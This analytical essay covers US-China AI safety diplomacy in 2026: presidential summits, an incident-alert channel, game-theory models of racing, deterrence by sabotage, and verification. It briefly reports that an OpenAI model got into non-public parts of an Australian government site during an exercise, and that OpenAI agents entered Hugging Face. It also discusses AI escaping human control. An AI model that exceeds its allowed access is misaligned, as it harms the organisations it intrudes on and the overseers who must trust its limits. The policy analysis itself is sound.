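Trump and Xi met on November 19 alongside a summit of Pacific countries. In the Chinese account, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

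The American account came from interviews and public remarks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails," but that "we didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told the Pacific summit that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. No definition followed, though back in Washington he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

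Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." That would extend the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to every use of force. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions," and said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower wording would allow an autonomous drone to choose a target in a battle that a general had ordered. The difference has practical consequences because the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier.

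According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with it, but he had used almost the same words in Washington without mentioning the military. After Lima, both governments had published the commitment in matching language, so each could quote it to the other. If Beijing now acted against Bessent's version of the new agreement, it could truthfully say that it had never published the agreement.

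The September texts also promised another round of the SI dialogue by or in November. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes. The published accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between presidents, not a working session of officials. The White House may count that meeting as the promised round, since The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) read the fact sheet as referring to Shenzhen. If so, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had promised nine days earlier has not yet taken place, at least in public.

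The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December should bring Trump and Xi together for a fourth time this year, and both have said they plan to attend. China has already signed one AI text under the American G20 presidency, the Carolina Principles of early September, which discourage governments from writing rules specifically for AI. At the Security Council, however, China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation.

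### Has either government used the channel?

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerts, and in November Bessent said they were still setting it up. Neither country has announced opening the channel or sending an alert.

The summer's break-ins could not have tested it, because they all came before the agreement. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Neither victim was Chinese.

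A better test came on December 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies had first reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Washington also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There is no public sign that Washington briefed Beijing.

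American officials had good reasons not to warn Beijing. A model had made a discovery, but nothing had gone out of control and nobody had been attacked, so the event may not count as an incident. To be useful, a warning would also have had to name the weak algorithms, and Chinese intelligence would then have known where to look. Beijing would have learned little more from a vague warning than from the companies' public statement. But Chinese banks and ministries presumably rely on much of the same mathematics, and this kind of surprise was what had first worried Beijing about Mythos.

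Washington may have sent a private message, since governments do not have to disclose when they use such a line. But without a published definition of an incident, neither Beijing nor anyone else can tell whether the Americans broke an understanding in December or had never made one that applied.

### Go-betweens and what earlier talks left behind

No third country carried messages or drafted terms for the new dialogue, but private individuals did some of this work. Reuters' source described Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as an important go-between who sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Mundie co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, and Microsoft has unusually deep ties in Beijing. In Zartman and Touval's terms he was a communicator, though the two governments could have spoken directly at any time. He could find out how a proposal would be received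 before an American official had to make it.

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, also took part in a meeting in Beijing in late August where the two sides discussed guardrails. It was a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials join scholars and former officials without formally negotiating. The Australian government had no part in it.

Some of the ideas in the new dialogue had circulated for years. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had asked national authorities to report incidents to one another. In May 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a scholar at Tsinghua's security center called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed narrow subjects instead, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises for AI emergencies, discussion of terminology, and ways of communicating about incidents. By November Bessent had promised exchanges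 on testing and an incident channel.

This overlap does not prove that either government took the ideas from unofficial talks. Warning a rival about accidents is an obvious idea with a famous precedent, and American officials said in May that they wanted a channel like those the two countries already had in other fields. But when the presidents wanted a result in September, their staff already had a proposal to draw on, and Chinese scholars with access to officials had argued for it in Beijing.

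Roytburg thought Xi's phrase about human control echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. But China had already accepted the idea in 2023, in its own initiative and at Bletchley, so Xi could repeat it at the White House without conceding anything.

The testing institutes could contribute more. If officials begin to compare tests, as Bessent wants, they will probably need the American center and the members of China's association that test models. Both could start from the guide to comparing evaluations that the safety institutes' network has published.

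## Whether safety cooperation can survive competition

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China each tightened controls on technology the other wanted, but their AI dialogue continued. Whether the dialogue can lead to more than talk depends partly on how each government weighs the danger of rushing against the advantage of getting ahead. The simple game below illustrates this with invented numbers.

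### A race with three levels of danger

Suppose two rival countries each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. If only one goes fast, it takes 10 points from the careful one. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. Going fast also raises the chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 200 points, so each added percentage point of risk lowers each country's score by 2 points on average. If both are careful, there is no added risk.

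| Risk that fast countries add | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast | A country's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 3 percentage points each | 0 each | Fast +4, careful −16 | −12 each | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| Uneven: 6 for the first, 3 for the second | 0 each | Fast −2, careful −22 | −18 each | The same as the rival |
| High: 6 percentage points each | 0 each | Fast −2, careful −22 | −24 each | Careful, whatever the rival does |

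Going fast always improves a country's position in the contest by 10 points, because it either wins 10 points from a careful rival or avoids losing 10 to a fast one. But the country loses 2 points for each percentage point of risk that its own speed adds. It therefore does better by going fast whenever that adds less than 5 percentage points of risk.

At low risk, both countries race and get a payoff of −12, though both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not change the outcome, since each country would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept it. At high risk, both countries are careful without any agreement.

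Diplomacy can do most when the risk is uneven. The first country to race might add more risk than the second, because it would be first to build a system that nobody knows how to control. Neither country wants to change course if both are careful, or if both race, which makes this a stag hunt, or assurance game. Compared with racing, being careful leaves a country 2 points better off if its rival is also careful and 4 points worse off if its rival races. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if the country thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will be careful.

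### Why a scare can restart talks, and when a mediator helps

A scare can change a government's estimate of the danger even if it doesn't trust its rival. Suppose both governments believe that racing adds 3 percentage points of risk, and then an alarming model convinces them that the first to rush adds 6. Each now wants to be careful if the other is, so each has a reason to find out what the other is doing. This fits the spring of 2026, when alarm over Claude Mythos led Washington and Beijing to return to a subject they had dropped.

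Safety cooperation can survive competition only if both governments are alarmed about AI risk. If Beijing still thinks the risk is low, it will race, and an American government that has come to see the risk as uneven will race too, because it expects China to move fast. Something like this may have happened at Geneva in 2024, where American delegates said the Chinese side treated the dangers they described as academic.

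The scare of 2026 did not visibly slow either country. Both governments responded mainly with talks and new restrictions on each other, and they feared Mythos mainly as a tool for attackers, which is only part of the danger in the game. In the game's terms, they may have started to see the risk as uneven while each still thought the chance that its rival would be careful was below two in three.

A mediator is most useful in that situation. The rivals cannot easily reassure each other, because a country that plans to race also wants its rival to be careful, since it then loses 2 points instead of 18. It would therefore make the same promise as a sincere country. A third party that has a reputation for honesty, or a way to check the promise, can make it believable. When the risk is low, carrying messages does not help. Only something that changes the payoffs would, such as a penalty for racing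 or convincing evidence that the danger is greater than the rivals think. Scientists from outside both governments can sometimes give that evidence to both at once.

The game leaves out that the United States and China start from unequal positions, that private companies make many of the decisions, and that the choice comes up repeatedly. Repetition can support cooperation even when the risk is low, because each country can punish the other's cheating in the next round, but only if it can detect the cheating.

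### The sceptics' case

After the Bletchley summit, Bill Drexel argued that Beijing subordinates shared problems to its rivalry with Washington. If he was right, a safety dialogue gives China one more thing to bargain with. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, lists precedents that support this view. China suspended climate talks and several military and police dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defense secretary called on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 Xi agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, a promise Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable.

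Drexel also told Henshall that Beijing's attitude might change if China's leaders decided that export controls had made it impossible to keep pace. They might then push for strict international rules to slow the Americans down. Robert Trager, who expected narrow cooperation to be possible, doubted that Washington could rely on export controls for long to govern AI.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire proposes a policy based on a similar idea. He led work on US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council and eventually wants limits on both countries, including modest ones on American models. He estimates that China is eight months behind and will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He thinks closing the gaps in export controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American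 AI enough to welcome limits on it, and would expect Washington to catch and punish any cheating. In the meantime, he would hold talks on safety but not on chips.

McGuire's argument explains why a country that is catching up might refuse limits. But he says any agreement now would be "impossible to verify," then relies on China's fear of detection to make a later one hold. That works only if better American models can solve the verification problem, which he does not show. A government falling further behind might also race harder or smuggle more chips. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, some experts think safety talks require sustained or tighter chip controls, while others think they require looser ones.

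McGuire also expected the Chinese delegation to use any dialogue to ask for chips. Xi did ask for looser controls in September 2026, but Beijing accepted a dialogue without them. This may mean the pressure worked, that Chinese companies now need American chips less, or that Mythos made the talks worth having for their own sake.

### Exchange without bargaining

A larger group of analysts wants the two governments to share information and postpone limits. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings of technical experts on a short list of problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces these dangers. The two sides would not trade concessions, and they would put off talks on red lines until they had built some confidence. They would also discuss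 how to make open models safer, without pressing China to stop releasing them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

Their idea of how this would work comes partly from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls the approach "AI safety in parallel." Each country would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would improve the methods available to both and show each what the other was doing. Sheehan argues that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but that a detailed conversation soon shows whether the officials have thought about it. He would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable even with an adversary, and would walk away if Beijing offered safety only in exchange for chips.

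Parallel action depends on the high-risk game, in which each government is better off being careful whatever its rival does. If the danger is low or uneven, a government that slowed down alone would fall behind, and talks would have to do more than inform each side. Sheehan's point about awareness is useful when the risk is uneven, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing.

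Some evidence suggests that China is acting on AI safety on its own account. Scott Singer notes in a May 2026 commentary that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites the research group Concordia AI's finding that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Company reporting has lagged behind this research, with only five of ten leading Chinese developers having reported any safety results alongside a release in the previous year.

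### Red lines, contact points and distrust

Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who suggested how an incident channel might work, wants the two governments to do more than exchange methods. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he wants them to set up a way to manage crises and agree on red lines for AI cyberattacks, biological risks, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by outside groups. If the governments agreed on these early, officials would not have to argue during a crisis about whether the other side had done something unacceptable. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that this was more than the next talks could deliver. In September the governments agreed on an incident channel but published no red lines, so both views were partly right.

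In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's security center assumes that the rivalry will continue. She suggests that the two governments first cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals, where their interests overlap most. They could name infrastructure that neither wants attacked and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyber activities. They could also appoint emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which is easier than building a full crisis system. One difficulty is that companies and universities understand frontier models best, but only governments have the authority to act in a national crisis.

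Xiao lists hostile steps on both sides since the Beijing summit in May. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots. A Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a meeting. But in November Washington restricted remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The meeting still took place, so Xiao's condition was not essential for holding one, but the presidents published no joint text on AI.

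Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 such topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost everything. The topics with the highest combined ratings were weapons of mass destruction, biological safeguards for models, non-state groups and nuclear risk. Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and none of the former officials was Chinese, so the survey shows how much negotiating experience with Beijing lowers expectations among Americans but provides little evidence of Beijing's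 view.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers think the rivals can restrain each other without agreeing on anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that if a country came close to building an AI that could dominate its rivals or escape control, those rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage it, and that no country would try because it would expect this response.

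They describe responses that escalate from spying to secret tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, missile strikes, and finally wider war. Since big data centers are hard to hide or protect, they think rivals can already threaten each other in this way. To keep the standoff stable, they want both sides to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Each side could then use the threat of sabotage to press for inspections.

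In the game, sabotage takes away the 10 points a country hopes to win by racing and destroys expensive equipment. If the threat of sabotage is believable, being careful becomes the better choice even when the risk of disaster is low.

The argument depends on attackers keeping their advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail unpredictably, which helps to conceal an attack. It also means that a government might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate, or miss the sabotage and so not be deterred. Deterrence therefore makes an incident channel more necessary. It also assumes that governments can tell when a rival project has become dangerous, which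 is a verification problem.

### What rivals can share safely

Most of these proposals involve sharing technical knowledge, so it matters which knowledge is safe to share. Bucknall and 21 colleagues from universities, think tanks and safety organizations weighed the dangers of joint research, such as leaked secrets and hidden flaws, in four areas of safety work. They relied on expert judgment based on published research, without any measurement, and did not compare how useful the four areas were.

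Some researchers favor cooperating on verification partly because it checks a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and usually reveals nothing new about how to build a better model. Developing the tools can still be risky, because a method built into chips may require detailed knowledge of the other country's hardware, and a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. The researchers suggest building the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

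They also favored shared procedures, such as safety frameworks and standards for protecting models from theft. These mostly consist of common knowledge and give nobody access to a rival's systems, although governments may try to write them to suit their own companies. The new US-China channel lacks one such procedure, a common definition of an "AI incident" that sets how serious an incident must be before someone reports it and whom they should tell.

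One paper found shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on, because computers and software built for safety research can also help develop or misuse powerful models. It found joint testing harder too, because techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction by default. Testing models for cyberattack abilities may also reveal what a country knows about its own weaknesses.

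Bessent has nevertheless promised an exchange on testing before release, which falls in one of the harder areas. But the authors say governments should not avoid these areas, and some tests are harmless to share. Singer recommends discussing how to organize a team that tries to make a model misbehave, while withholding the prompts that extract sensitive information and any specialized biological knowledge. Sheehan would move the conversation to general approaches if the details proved too dangerous.

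### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Countries also need to mean roughly the same things when they talk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They include laws, standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and descriptions of new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages, labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed, and rated the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

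| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts, companies and others together |
| Moderate | Weak performance in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; poor cybersecurity | Tests, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
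| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; trial projects |

The agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on the dangers that brought governments to Bletchley Park. Both countries' documents mention weapons of mass destruction, but they treat the risk differently. Biden's order focused on how much more an AI system would help someone build a weapon than the internet would. One Chinese testing program put hazardous chemicals in a broad category of forbidden content that also included gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. American documents also contained much more about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

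The American half of this comparison is badly dated. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. The study acknowledges this, and also that agreement in documents does not show where talks would be most useful. The researchers discussed their ratings until they reached consensus, but did not measure how often independent raters would have agreed.

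Their main recommendation was that the governments discuss how to test for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models from non-state groups. Bessent chose similar subjects a year later, even though agreement in the documents was strongest on other topics. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies, so they are not independent support for the same agenda.

### Verification

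The disagreement over mutual limits is mostly about verification. Suppose racing adds so little risk that it gains a country 4 points whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than 4 points would remove the temptation to cheat if cheating were always detected, but the penalty would have to exceed 40 if only one case in ten were detected. As detection gets worse, the penalty needed soon becomes larger than any government could impose on a nuclear power.

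R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that governments should not sign limits they cannot verify, because such limits constrain only the countries that comply. The free-market think tank cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' warships, and the Biological Weapons Convention, under which complying countries failed to detect Soviet cheating. It supports dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis lines because they don't leave a country worse off for acting honestly.

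Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, accepts much of this diagnosis but is more hopeful. In an essay in Arab News, he writes that inspectors can count missiles but cannot count algorithms or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. The line between nuclear power stations and bombs is fairly clear, whereas the same AI model may help with both medical research and weapons. Several competing companies build the models, and experts disagree about how powerful they will become. Sullivan concludes that governments should start early, because the rules and inspections for nuclear weapons took years to devise.

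Some promises about AI are much easier to check than others. The easiest would be a government's promise that its companies will delay the public release of a dangerous open model, because anyone could discover a breach by downloading the model. That promise would burden China more than the United States. Limits on large data centers are harder to check, but satellite images, electricity use and chip sales provide some evidence. Training a dangerous model, or using one in secret, leaves much less evidence, so the promises that would matter most if a model escaped control are the hardest to check.

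Researchers are working on the hard cases. Chips could record how much computing a training run used, and mathematical methods might prove that the record was true without revealing the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe both as immature, and any device would have to resist tampering by the government that owned the building where it was installed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Each country would then need to trust that the inspector had no hidden flaws. A third country or an international group of scientists could help by building and testing the inspector in public, much as Swedish seismologists did with methods for detecting nuclear explosions.

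On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In automated development, AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. This process could speed up beyond what people can supervise, and no company wants to slow down alone. The signatories worry about a danger that companies and countries cannot escape by each being careful separately.

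The usual objection to a pause is that China will not pause. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says Washington should ask China whether it would. It proposes an emergency phone line, an agreed definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, and a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions. It also wants the two governments to declare research on controlling AI a public good. The September 2026 agreement covers the phone line, and Bessent has spoken about comparing tests, but the two governments have not published a definition of a threat that would make them slow down.

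### Four kinds of result

The results of the talks since 2023 fall into four kinds, listed here from least to most demanding for governments. Shared words are statements that both governments endorse. A standing channel lets officials talk between summits. Joint technical work is work that experts from both countries produce together. Mutual restraint means that each country refrains from something it would otherwise have done. The table sorts the agreements that both governments accepted into these kinds and lists the next event that tested each one.

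| Agreement | Kind of result | Next test | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague text on military AI, February 2023 | Shared words | US chip rules, October 2023 | Barely: China refused the next text and both refused the third |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared words | US listing of Zhipu, January 2025 | Yes, but later summits dropped most of its subject |
| Woodside agreement and Geneva talks, 2023 to 2024 | Standing channel | Chip dispute and US election, 2024 | No, it ended after one meeting |
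| Two United Nations resolutions, 2024 | Shared words | New US government, 2025 | The texts did; American support for the UN's work did not |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2025 | Joint technical work, with other countries | New US government, 2025 | Partly: Washington withdrew its backing, but scientists stayed |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Shared words | US listing of Zhipu, January 2025 | Yes, neither government has withdrawn it |
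| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Shared words, without the word "risk" | US accusations of copying, April 2026 | Yes |
| Beijing agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | Standing channel | US limits on foreign access to Mythos, June 2026 | Yes, talks began in September |
| Washington agreement on an incident channel, September 2026 | Standing channel, on paper | Chinese and US technology controls, October and November 2026 | So far, but neither side has announced that it is open |
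| Further UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Standing channel, with other countries | None yet | Too early to tell |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Shared words, reported only by the Americans | None yet | Too early to tell |

Both countries also accepted the G20's Carolina Principles in September 2026, but that text discourages rules for AI and does not limit any danger. Companies have made pledges separately, as Zhipu did in Seoul.

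No agreement since 2023 amounts to mutual restraint. The Lima statement comes closest, but neither government had planned to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons. If the Shenzhen understanding covered every military decision, it would require both militaries to give up something useful, but Beijing has not confirmed it in writing.

Shared language has lasted well, mostly because keeping it requires so little. Of the two standing channels between Washington and Beijing, the Geneva talks ended after a dispute over chips and a change of government, while the 2026 dialogue leaves chips out and is run by negotiators who also have a trade truce to protect. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, found that older channels, such as the talks between the two militaries on safety at sea, can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both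 sides get something practical from them. The 2026 dialogue has a fairly narrow subject, but no published schedule beyond November.

It has also not faced the kind of event that broke earlier channels. Kimmel's examples include a visit to Taiwan, the 2001 collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet, and NATO's 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. The export rules of October and November 2026 were a milder test, because both governments had traded such measures for years and learned to keep talking despite them.
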